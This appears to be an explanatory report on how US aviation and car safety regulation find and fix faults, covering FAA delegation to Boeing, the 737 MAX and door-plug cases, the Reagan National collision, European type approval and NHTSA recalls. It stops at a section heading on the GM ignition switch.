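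Boeing probably expected too much of pilots. Crews at two airlines lost control after the same failure within five months, and both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. Some people blamed the airlines instead. Lion Air did have a poor safety record, and a better maintenance log could have helped the second crew.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer, but did not use its power to ground the fleet while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, later than most other regulators, and let it fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and can push the nose down only once each time the angle gets too high.

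### How far delegation was to blame

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks. In October 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for supervising 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the agency. That is more than 60 employees for each engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work.

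In a 2016 company survey, 39% of Boeing's representatives reported "undue pressure". World of Aviation quotes the inspector general's finding that the same engineer sometimes worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process. This strengthens the case against the process, because a dangerous design passed without anyone breaking the rules.

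But deception may also have mattered. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who set training requirements, though a jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. Those officials were government employees doing work the FAA hadn't delegated, so ending delegation wouldn't have protected them from false information. Even if FAA staff made every finding, they would still depend on the manufacturer's data. If more FAA engineers had worked on MCAS, they would have been more likely to ask why it used only one sensor, though they too might have accepted Boeing's assumption about pilots.

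### The 2020 reforms

In December 2020, Congress partly reversed the 2005 change by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under Title 49 of the US Code, the FAA has had to approve each new member of a company's design unit since January 2022. It has 30 days to decide, can withdraw its approval later, and can't delegate the decision back to the company. A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a unit member's work faces a civil penalty.

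The law also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and it requires the FAA to check assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating a finding about a critical design feature. Both requirements address what went wrong with MCAS more directly than the new rules on staff selection do, because better-qualified unit members wouldn't have helped if they still had no duty to pass on what they knew.

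An expert panel that the law set up spent a year examining Boeing. Its 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, found that Boeing had reorganized its unit in ways that made interference harder, but that managers could still punish unit members through their pay or by ranking them for furloughs. The inspector general lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, including one that the FAA update its rule for modified designs like the MAX.

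Pressure on the FAA can also come from outside the delegated unit. Senate Commerce Committee staff, drawing on whistleblowers' accounts, reported that Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

### The door plug and Boeing's restored authority

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an emergency exit opening that the airline didn't need. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair some rivets and closed it without refitting the four bolts that held it in place. They hadn't recorded the job, so no inspector knew to check it. The FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume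 Certifying Its Own 737 MAX*.

The door plug's design was sound, so a stricter type certificate wouldn't have prevented the Alaska Airlines accident. Taking the final inspection away from Boeing wouldn't have prevented it either, because the FAA had already done that. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) says Boeing lost this authority in response to the door plug accident, but the FAA's dates show that the loss came first. The FAA was responsible for certifying the Alaska aircraft, and its inspectors also didn't notice that bolts were missing behind a cabin panel.

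The FAA (2025) began returning this authority on September 29, 2025, when it let Boeing and FAA inspectors issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. Over eight months, the FAA (2026) reported similar findings about production quality whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates, and it returned full authority to Boeing from July 20, 2026. The agency said its inspectors could now spend more time on the production line, looking for problems earlier.

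Alternating weeks made for a fairly good comparison, since the same factories built both sets of aircraft. It could show whether Boeing's inspectors were noticeably more lenient about common faults, but not much about rare ones. If Boeing built 40 MAXs a month and split the certification evenly with the FAA, each would have certified about 160 in eight months. A fault in one aircraft per thousand would have had only a 15% chance of appearing in each group. The door plug case gives a better reason for the change, because an inspector who watches the work may see a missing bolt before a wall panel covers it.

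Boeing's restored authority covers individual aircraft of designs that the FAA has already approved, but not the approval of new designs. When Boeing regained the authority, the smallest version of the MAX, the MAX-7, still had no type certificate, so airlines couldn't fly it. The FAA (2026) approved it two weeks later, after "almost a decade of extensive review". The agency had required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and the engine anti-ice system, which could have overheated and weakened the structure around it.

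### What a carmaker certifies

The 1966 vehicle safety law requires each car standard to be practicable, to meet a need for safety and to be "stated in objective terms". Objectivity matters because carmakers certify their own cars and face penalties for false declarations. They have to be able to find out in advance whether a car complies, and their tests should produce the same result as NHTSA's. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court wanted compliance to depend on instrument readings rather than opinion. It sent back part of a crash protection standard because NHTSA hadn't specified the test dummy precisely enough, so two laboratories could have crashed identical cars and reached different results.

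This requirement limits what NHTSA can demand in a car standard. Anyone with a test track can measure whether a car stops within 70 meters, but predicting whether a crew would cope with a failed sensor takes judgment. The FAA can ask experts to make that judgment because it approves each design. NHTSA would struggle to enforce a standard that only required electronic steering to be acceptably safe. Self-certification therefore helps explain why federal car standards cover particular equipment and include no general limit on dangerous failures.

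With the label on a new car, the carmaker certifies that the vehicle met every federal safety standard in force when it was built. The certification doesn't mean that the car is free of defects, or safe in ways that no standard covers. The carmaker chooses its own tests, but it breaks the law if it certifies a car when, with reasonable care, it would have had reason to know that the certification was false. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations was about $139 million, or $139 per car for a company that sold a million cars, not including the cost of a recall.

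For its own checks, NHTSA buys cars from ordinary dealers, so that a carmaker can't supply a specially prepared one, and pays independent laboratories to test them. Testing one car is a good way to find a flaw that every car of that model shares, such as a weak seat mounting, but it would almost certainly miss a bad weld in one car out of a thousand. Every aircraft gets an airworthiness inspection, but that can also miss a rare mistake, as it did with the door plug.

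### Type approval in Europe

European countries approve cars before sale under a system similar to the one for aircraft. A carmaker applies to a national authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, with documents and test results for the new model. A testing company accredited by the authority usually runs or witnesses the tests, and the carmaker pays for them. The authority also checks that the factory can keep building cars that match the approved design. The carmaker then issues a certificate for each car, much as Boeing now does for each 737.

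Approval before sale lets regulators cover matters that are hard to reduce to a single test. A carmaker using complex electronic steering, for example, has to explain its safety analysis to the assessors, which US rules don't require.

The European system has its own conflicts of interest. Approval in one EU country is valid in all of them, so carmakers can choose an authority they expect to be quick or lenient, and testing companies compete for their business. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them. Both European authorities and the EPA had approved the cars, since the United States requires government approval before sale for emissions, though not for safety. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, which suggests that approval before sale works poorly without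 testing afterwards.

The European Union drew the same conclusion. Since September 2020 its members have had to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before. The European Commission can also test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules.

There is little evidence on whether type approval makes cars safer. In 2023 road crashes killed about 120 people per million in the United States and 46 per million in the European Union. But the rate was about 50 in Canada, which has similar standards to the United States and also lets carmakers certify their own cars. Self-certification therefore can't explain most of the gap between Europe and the United States. Part of the gap arises because Americans drive more.

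A 2015 study by the University of Michigan and Swedish researchers compared the vehicles more directly, using American and European crash records. It found that European cars protected people better in front and side crashes, while American cars did better in rollovers. European mirrors also seemed to prevent more lane-change crashes. These differences reflect what each set of standards requires, so they don't show whether government compliance checks before sale improve safety. Carmakers with good test records would probably pass under either system. Government approval would matter most for a careless manufacturer, or for a new technology that existing tests don't cover.

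### Whether aviation certifies itself too

The Columbian describes the MAX's approval as "virtual self-certification". That is fair for MCAS, because the FAA's certification engineers didn't know enough about the final version to question it. But it is too strong a description of aviation generally. The FAA kept 12 of the 91 tasks on the MAX for itself and could have taken back any of the others.

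The FAA can also refuse to approve an aircraft, as it did for years with the MAX-7, whereas NHTSA has to wait until a car is on sale and then show that something is wrong with it. An aircraft manufacturer can't deliver the aircraft or collect most of the price until the FAA approves it, so it has a strong reason to answer the agency's questions. A carmaker under investigation can usually keep selling cars until NHTSA proves its case.

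The FAA has authority over delegated staff that NHTSA doesn't have over a carmaker's engineers. It can reject them, direct their work and dismiss them from the role. But their employer still controls their pay, so they are less independent in practice than in law. In a 2020 survey that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites, 54% of FAA employees in the certification service thought the agency didn't delegate appropriately.

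The best argument for delegation is that manufacturers' engineers know their products far better than any regulator could, which is why aviation authorities around the world delegate. Delegation also saves time. The FAA's certification work grew fivefold in the 50 years to 1993, and without delegation, safer new designs would take longer to replace older ones. In 2005 the FAA said that companies' approvals were as good as its own.

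Supporters can also point to airlines' safety record. From 2010 to 2018, when delegation was most extensive, accidents on US airlines killed one passenger. This is good evidence that flying can be very safe under delegation, but the figure leaves out the 346 people who died on the MAX, because both crashes happened abroad. Many of the aircraft that US airlines flew in those years were also approved before the 2005 program began.

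Ending delegation would mean hiring well over a thousand specialists, and the FAA would have to recruit most of them from the companies it regulates. Closer supervision would be much cheaper. If an FAA engineer costs $200,000 a year, quadrupling the 24 who oversaw Boeing in 2019 would cost about $14.4 million a year, roughly what the Department of Transportation would pay to prevent one death. Over the 17 years since Boeing joined the program, the total would be about $245 million. Preventing the two MAX crashes would have been worth $4.9 billion at the same value per life, so the extra engineers would have been worth their cost if they had at least a 5% chance of catching the flaw in MCAS.

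## How aviation finds and corrects faults in service

Design approval misses some faults, as it did with MCAS, so airline safety also depends on checks made after an aircraft enters service. Some of these checks protect a single flight, while others gather evidence from thousands of flights so that the FAA can correct a fault wherever it occurs.

| Check | What it catches | Who runs it | What it can compel |
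|---|---|---|---|
| Second pilot | The other pilot's mistakes | Airline | Can challenge the other pilot or take over |
| Maintenance | Wear and damage | Airline | Can keep the aircraft on the ground |
| Dispatch | Bad weather, too little fuel | Airline | Can stop a flight from leaving |
| Air traffic control | Aircraft on converging paths | FAA | Pilots must obey, except in an emergency |
| Collision warning | Conflicts that people missed | Airline, under FAA rules | Crews train to obey its commands |
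| Confidential reports | Errors and near misses | NASA, airlines, FAA | Nothing |
| Pooled flight data | Patterns across many flights | FAA and a contractor | Nothing |
| Investigation | Causes of accidents | NTSB | Can demand evidence, but not changes |
| Airworthiness directive | Unsafe conditions in a design | FAA | Repair by a deadline |
| Grounding | Dangers too urgent to wait | FAA | No flights until the danger is fixed |

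A dispatcher is a licensed airline employee who plans the route and fuel and shares legal responsibility for the flight with the captain. TCAS, the collision warning system on most airliners, sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and works out how soon each could meet the airliner. It first gives a traffic advisory, a voice saying "Traffic, traffic". If the aircraft keep getting closer, it gives a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb or descend.

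The people who collect reports, analyze flight data and investigate accidents often learn about a hazard first, but they depend on the FAA to order its removal.

### Reports and pooled data

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

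The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the next year and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes how specialists screen each report for hazards and alert the people responsible if the danger is urgent. They then remove identifying details and add the report to a public database. The FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone, unless they involve accidents or crimes.

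Many airlines also run their own programs, in which managers, the union and the FAA review each report together. They can't use an accepted report to discipline an employee, but they reject reports that involve gross negligence, alcohol or deliberate falsification.

People can report only what they notice, so airlines also download data from their aircraft. A pilot may not realize that an approach was too fast, but the recorder will show it. The FAA's data-sharing program combines these recordings with pilots' reports and radar tracks. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, and digital data from more than 32 million flights. A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identities before anyone else sees the data.

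Airlines share their mistakes because the program keeps them confidential, but confidentiality also limits who can learn from them. The NTSB can request data only in connection with particular airline accidents, and even then it needs the program board's approval.

### How the FAA orders a repair

An airworthiness directive lists the affected aircraft, the inspection or repair they need, and the deadline, which may be a date or a number of flights. An airline can propose a different repair if it shows that its method is safe enough.

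The FAA usually publishes a draft directive and invites comments, which can take months. In an emergency it skips this step. The day after a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, it barred about 171 aircraft of that model from flying until their operators had inspected them. Foreign regulators usually adopt directives from the country where the aircraft was designed, so one directive can reach almost every aircraft of that design.

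### Layers of defense

James Reason, a British psychologist, compared a system like this to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier against harm, and its holes are weaknesses. In the version that *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes, the holes open and close at random, and an accident happens when holes in every slice line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that Reason separated active failures, mistakes by front-line workers, from latent failures, such as a bad management decision or a flawed design. A latent failure may cause no harm for years, until someone makes the mistake that exposes it.

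In this model, as with backup computers, multiplying the barriers' failure rates gives the chance that all of them fail only if the failures are independent. Suppose that each of three barriers fails on one flight in 100 on average, but on one in ten of the 5% of flights in difficult conditions. All three would then fail together on about one flight in 20,000, instead of the one in a million found by multiplying their average rates. Testing each barrier separately would not reveal the difference.

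Critics also object that the Swiss cheese model is static. Safeguard's *pure reason* argues that the model can't explain how defenses wear away gradually, although Reason once drew a mouse nibbling at one of the slices that represent them.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more basic objection in the 1980s. He argued that in some systems the parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to stop. He called accidents in such systems "normal", meaning unavoidable rather than frequent. Adding safeguards may not help, because each new one is another part that can interact with the rest. A working safeguard can also hide a fault in another one, and it may encourage people to take more risks.

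Collision warnings caused this kind of trouble in July 2002, when two aircraft were converging over Überlingen in Germany. The onboard warning system, TCAS, instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but a controller who didn't know this told the first crew to descend. That crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. Without TCAS, the controller's instruction might have separated them.

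Aviation authorities responded by clarifying that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. Perrow was right that a new safeguard can create a new kind of accident, but regulators could fix this problem without giving up TCAS. Airlines' safety record over the past two decades also makes it hard to argue that added safeguards generally do more harm than good. Perrow's argument is strongest as a reason to remove a hazard where possible instead of adding another warning about it.

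### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The wreckage and both flight recorders sank in water nearly 4,000 meters deep.

Investigators' one early clue was a set of 24 maintenance messages that the aircraft had automatically sent by satellite in its last minutes. Some showed that its speed readings disagreed. The A330 measures its speed with three pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. All three on this aircraft were the same model, and ice crystals could block them all at once.

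At the end of August 2009, long before anyone found the wreck, European regulators banned the probe model and ordered airlines to fit a rival manufacturer's probes in at least two of the three positions. The FAA issued a similar directive days later.

France's accident investigation bureau couldn't tell from the messages why a brief loss of speed readings had brought down an airliner that was otherwise working, so it needed the flight recorders. Search crews listened for the recorders' locator beacons in 2009 but heard nothing, and later searches didn't find the wreck either. Analysts then mapped its likely locations on the assumption that both beacons had failed, and in April 2011 an underwater search found the wreck in just over a week.

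The recorders showed that the autopilot had disconnected when the probes iced over. One of the copilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Correct speed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognized the stall. The warning system made the stall harder to recognize because it treated very low speed readings as invalid and went silent. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the stall warning therefore came back on. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

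The bureau's final report, in July 2012, found that the copilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. In 2014 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, adopted new worldwide standards for training pilots to prevent and recover from stalls and other losses of control. The FAA gave US airlines until 2019 to train pilots for full stalls in simulators, though the crash of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo in 2009 did more to prompt its rule. Pilots had often practiced recovering from a stall with as little loss of height as possible, but they now learn to lower the nose first, even if the aircraft loses height.

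The response to flight 447 succeeded, but it came late. In the year or so before the crash, Air France pilots had reported nine temporary losses of speed readings on the airline's A330s and similar A340s, and the airline was just starting to replace the probes. European regulators hadn't made replacement compulsory because they expected crews to handle the problem. Boeing assumed much the same about MCAS. The training also came too late for an AirAsia crew who stalled an Airbus A320 in December 2014, killing 162 people.

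### The collision near Reagan National

On the evening of January 29, 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342 was approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington from the south. About five minutes before the airplane collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, a controller asked the airplane's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, and they agreed. Only about 7% of airplanes arriving from the south used runway 33. The path to it crossed Route 4, a helicopter route along the Potomac River, and the Black Hawk was flying down that route with three people aboard.

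Helicopters on that part of Route 4 had to stay at or below 200 feet. Even a helicopter that obeyed this limit and kept to the riverbank could pass only about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal path to runway 33. The FAA had set no exact distance from the bank, and the gap was smaller further out over the river.

The NTSB reconstructed the last two minutes. The controller told the helicopter about a jet "circling" to runway 33, but that word didn't reach the helicopter because of poor radio reception. Five airplanes were approaching from the south in the dark. The Army instructor said the jet was in sight and asked for visual separation, which meant the helicopter crew would watch the jet and keep clear of it. The controller agreed. The NTSB concluded that the instructor hadn't positively identified the jet.

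About 20 seconds before the collision, an alarm warned the controller of the conflict. He asked if the helicopter crew could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds during that instruction and blocked the key words. The instructor again said the jet was in sight. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact. The aircraft collided at 278 feet, killing all 67 people aboard.

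Several safeguards had failed together, and they were far from independent. The controller's question, which looked like a second check, relied on the same instructor who had already made the mistake. Darkness and city lights made it hard for either crew to see the other aircraft. The controller was also handling both helicopters and airplanes, with 12 aircraft on his frequencies. The tower had enough staff to split the job, but the supervisor hadn't done so. The controller had 20 seconds, and *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) cites a study in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect abnormal events.

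The jet's TCAS worked as designed. It sounded a "Traffic, traffic" alert about 20 seconds before the collision, but the alert did not give the helicopter's location. It gave no command to climb because its designers had blocked such commands below 900 feet during descent to avoid false alarms near airports. In NTSB simulations, a newer system that could give commands down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%.

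The Army crew was too high partly because of their altimeters, which measure height from air pressure. Even with errors within the allowed range, a helicopter could be well above the height its altimeter showed, and the Army hadn't made sure its pilots knew this. A height limit that left 75 feet of clearance was therefore unsafe even for a crew who tried to follow it.

### The evidence before the crash

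The danger near Reagan National appeared in several databases before the collision.

| Source | Period | Encounters between airplanes and helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, including 85 within 1,500 feet and 200 feet |
| Airliners' recorders | 2021–2024 | 5,328 TCAS traffic advisories and 78 commands |
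| Airline pilots' reports | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 close calls |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 close calls |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019–February 2025 | None near the airport |

The largest figure, 15,214 encounters, is the weakest evidence. Many of those encounters may have involved crews who could see each other and were following the rules, and they made up only 1.6% of airline operations at Reagan National. The airport also had fewer TCAS commands per flight than the national average and ranked 114th of 257 airports, so an analyst using that ranking to look for dangerous airports would have had little reason to pick it.

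But the ranking was misleading, because TCAS gives no commands close to the ground. The altitude limit that silenced the last warning in the jet had also kept the most dangerous encounters out of the data. TCAS does give traffic advisories at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport didn't record them for later analysis. PSA required its pilots to report commands but not advisories.

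Radar data could have filled the gap. A study after the accident looked at 523 helicopter flights over 13 months on the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened. Nearly half flew above the height limit at some point. The FAA already had these data but hadn't used them to look for helicopters flying too high.

### Why nobody acted

After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers at the tower formed a working group. The group proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, but managers didn't adopt the idea, and members recalled hearing little about why. The group also proposed marking collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

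A computer system elsewhere in the FAA flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls over the same period. The NTSB found that reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. A flight can follow every rule and still come dangerously close to another aircraft if the route itself is unsafe.

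The Army knew even less, because it didn't take part in the FAA's data-sharing program and hadn't funded a program to monitor its helicopters' flight data. The battalion's safety officer spent about three-quarters of his working time on other matters, such as preventing slips and falls. Helicopter operators often never learned that their aircraft had set off a warning in an airliner. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out, which suggests that simply passing on the information could have reduced the risk.

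Visual separation had worked thousands of times, which also made its danger harder to see. Controllers therefore came to rely on it to keep traffic moving, and they described a "make it work" attitude. Critics say the Swiss cheese model leaves out this slow erosion of safety.

The FAA could have corrected the route quickly after the near collision in 2013. When the collision happened about 12 years later, it restricted helicopter flights immediately and removed that part of Route 4 from its charts within seven weeks. At today's value of a statistical life, preventing the 67 deaths would have been worth about $950 million. Rerouting helicopters has costs, especially for police and medical flights, but they are unlikely to approach that amount.

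### Investigating without regulating or blaming

The FAA designed the helicopter route, employed the controllers and regulated the airline. If it had also led the investigation, it would have had strong reason to focus on the helicopter crew. The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to act on warnings, though the board also found that the crew had failed to keep clear of the jet. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that the board could criticize the department's agencies, including the FAA.

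The separation isn't complete. The NTSB lets the FAA, manufacturers, airlines and unions help gather evidence because they know the equipment and procedures best. They also have reputations to protect, so the board writes its own analysis. It still depends on others for information, and it complained that in this investigation the FAA repeatedly failed to supply what it had requested.

Separating investigation from blame encourages people to talk. Federal law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, and the board can't fine or prosecute anyone. But employers can still punish people. One FAA safety specialist wouldn't speak to investigators about Reagan National until she had retired, and others said they feared retaliation. The FAA reassigned the tower's managers after the collision, which the NTSB thought conflicted with the FAA's stated principles on safety culture.

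When the NTSB sends the FAA a recommendation, the Department of Transportation has 90 days to say whether the agency will follow it and, if not, why. The board can only argue, repeat the recommendation or record the response as unacceptable.

In 2016, after two midair collisions, the NTSB asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers to use those accidents in controllers' training. The companies agreed, but the FAA pointed to other training it had given and said in 2022 that it didn't intend to include the accidents. The board marked the FAA's response "unacceptable" in 2023 and closed the matter. After the 2025 collision, investigators found that none of the Reagan National controllers recognized the name of the training the FAA had cited.

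One reason not to make the NTSB's recommendations binding is that its task is to prevent accidents, and it doesn't have to compare the costs of its recommendations with their benefits. If they were binding, the FAA would have had to adopt the rule on infant seats, which it expected to cause more deaths than it prevented. The weakness of letting the FAA decide is that it also rules on recommendations about its own air traffic control, where it has more to lose by admitting a fault.

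### The bill on collision alerts

The FAA's longest dispute with the NTSB over this kind of accident was about ADS-B. An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its position, and one with ADS-B In can receive those broadcasts and show its pilots where other aircraft are. The FAA requires ADS-B Out in busy airspace but does not require ADS-B In. In 2008 the NTSB told the FAA that leaving out ADS-B In was a mistake.

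Congress shares responsibility for what followed. In 2012 it told the FAA to start work on requiring ADS-B In for some busy airspace, but it repealed that instruction in 2018, before the FAA had issued a rule. In 2021 the NTSB recommended the technology for air tours and for small charter and commuter aircraft. The FAA declined, and in November 2024, less than three months before the collision, it repeated that its existing rules were adequate.

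According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a system using ADS-B In could have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, about 40 seconds earlier than TCAS did. It would also have indicated where to look. At the board's hearing on the accident, an FAA official said the agency now supported requiring it.

The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed its own version in April 2026. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, reported that the two chambers still hadn't agreed by their August recess. By November they had settled the ADS-B In requirement but not the military provisions, according to Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. The committees announced a final agreement on December 7, 2026. Both chambers still have to pass the agreed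 text, and the president has to sign it, before it becomes law.

The agreed bill would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on every aircraft that must have ADS-B Out, including military aircraft. Daleo (2026) reports in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* that larger aircraft would need built-in systems with visual and audible alerts, while some others could use portable devices. The collision is a reason to be careful with portable devices. Both Army pilots had tablets that could have shown the jet and sounded an alert 48 seconds before impact, but the tablets weren't connected to their helmets. Army pilots told investigators that a crew flying low at night was unlikely to be looking at the tablets.

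The bill would also narrow the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting their position. Routine and proficiency flights would no longer qualify, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The Black Hawk was on a pilot's annual evaluation flight and wasn't broadcasting, but the NTSB found that the lack of a broadcast didn't contribute to the accident. Radar was already tracking the helicopter, and the jet had no equipment to receive a broadcast.

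The requirement to review helicopter routes nationwide may therefore matter more than the change to the military exemption, because it deals with the hazard itself and the FAA can redraw a chart much faster than airlines and the military can refit their fleets. Daleo reports that 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations from the accident remain open.

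## How car recalls find and correct faults

NHTSA relies heavily on drivers' complaints and information from manufacturers to find faults in cars. The police investigate most serious crashes, but mainly to find out which driver was at fault. No federal board looks for the cause of every fatal crash, and carmakers don't pool data from their vehicles as airlines do.

### From a complaint to a recall

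Drivers send NHTSA more than 6,000 complaints a month, according to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Manufacturers must also file early-warning reports, most of them quarterly. The reports list claims that a defect killed or injured someone, and count warranty repairs, complaints and property damage by component. In 2019 the agency received 75,267 complaints, found that 32,482 needed further review, and opened 37 new investigations.

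To choose what to investigate, staff rate how badly a fault could hurt people, whether a driver would notice it in time, and how often it occurs. On a sample chart, a fault that could kill without warning is yellow at the lowest of five frequencies and red at the other four. A fault that causes only minor injuries is green at every frequency except the highest. The chart does not include repair costs.

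An investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA asks the manufacturer for technical documents and details of complaints and claims. If these don't resolve the question, NHTSA begins an engineering analysis, in which it may test parts or ask other carmakers about similar ones. If the evidence shows a safety defect and the manufacturer still hasn't acted, NHTSA can ask for a recall and then order one. The Justice Department can enforce the order in court, but manufacturers usually agree to a recall long before that.

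The law defines a safety defect as one that creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash. It sets no numerical limit like the FAA's one in a billion. Two cases against General Motors (GM) clarified the test. In 1975 a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in ordinary use or foreseeable misuse, not counting normal wear. In 1977 the same court held that a sudden loss of steering was an unreasonable risk even though GM expected few more injuries. NHTSA doesn't have to show that a recall would pass a cost-benefit test, so some recalls, probably including Toyota's for sticking pedals, cost more than they are worth.

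A manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about the defect. It must write to owners within 60 days of that report. If the parts aren't ready by then, it must write again when they are.

### How many cars get repaired

Manufacturers issued 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, covering 29.3 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). The agency "influenced" only 102 of them, meaning the manufacturer acted at its urging during or after an investigation. But those 102 recalls covered half the vehicles, averaging about 145,000 each, compared with 18,000 for the rest. Manufacturers start most recalls without an investigation, and NHTSA's pressure seems to matter most for the large, expensive ones.

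A high number of recalls can reflect closer checking as well as worse cars. Ford issued a record 152 recalls in 2025, almost three times as many as Honda in second place, according to Fox Business' *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year*. In November 2024, Ford settled with NHTSA over a late recall and agreed to re-examine its earlier ones, so closer checking may explain some of the increase.

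NHTSA measures how many vehicles get fixed with this formula:

completion rate = vehicles repaired ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles scrapped, stolen, exported or otherwise out of reach)

The average completion rate for recalls issued in 2024 was 73.4%, but that average counts a recall of 100 trucks as heavily as a recall of a million cars. Weighted by the number of vehicles, the rate for recalls from 2012 to 2022 was 65.8%, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). At that rate, the 2025 recalls would leave up to 10 million repairs undone. The true number could be higher or lower, because NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) says the agency can't verify the manufacturers' counts.

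Owners get about 87% of recall repairs done on cars up to three years old. These cars go back to dealers for warranty work, and the dealers know who owns them. Older cars change hands, so recall letters go to the wrong address. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not have been receiving its notices.

Delays in providing a remedy also lower repair rates. About 80% of vehicles get repaired when the remedy is ready within 60 days, but only about half when it takes more than a year. From 2021 to 2025, manufacturers had a remedy ready within two months for 79% of recalls, but those recalls covered only 53% of recalled vehicles. Larger recalls tend to take longer because they need more parts.

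### A smaller agency

NHTSA had 554 employees in January 2026, 30% fewer than its 2024 peak of 790, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). Most of the loss came in 2025, when the Trump administration paid federal staff to leave. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the department hadn't cut any safety-critical employees, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025). The agency doesn't plan to replace the people it lost. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* requests money for the equivalent of 544 full-time staff.

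NHTSA influenced 102 vehicle recalls in 2025, up from 40 in 2024. *Open for Business*, by the law firm Sidley, counted 28 new defect investigations between mid-March and November 2025, up from 21 in the same months of 2024. But opening an investigation takes far less work than finishing one, and many of the 2025 recalls probably grew out of work that staff did before they left. NHTSA's investigations office was already slow when it had more people. In 2023 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the office had missed its deadlines for all five types of investigation examined. If the staff cuts do harm, faults will probably take longer to find.

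### The General Motors ignition switch

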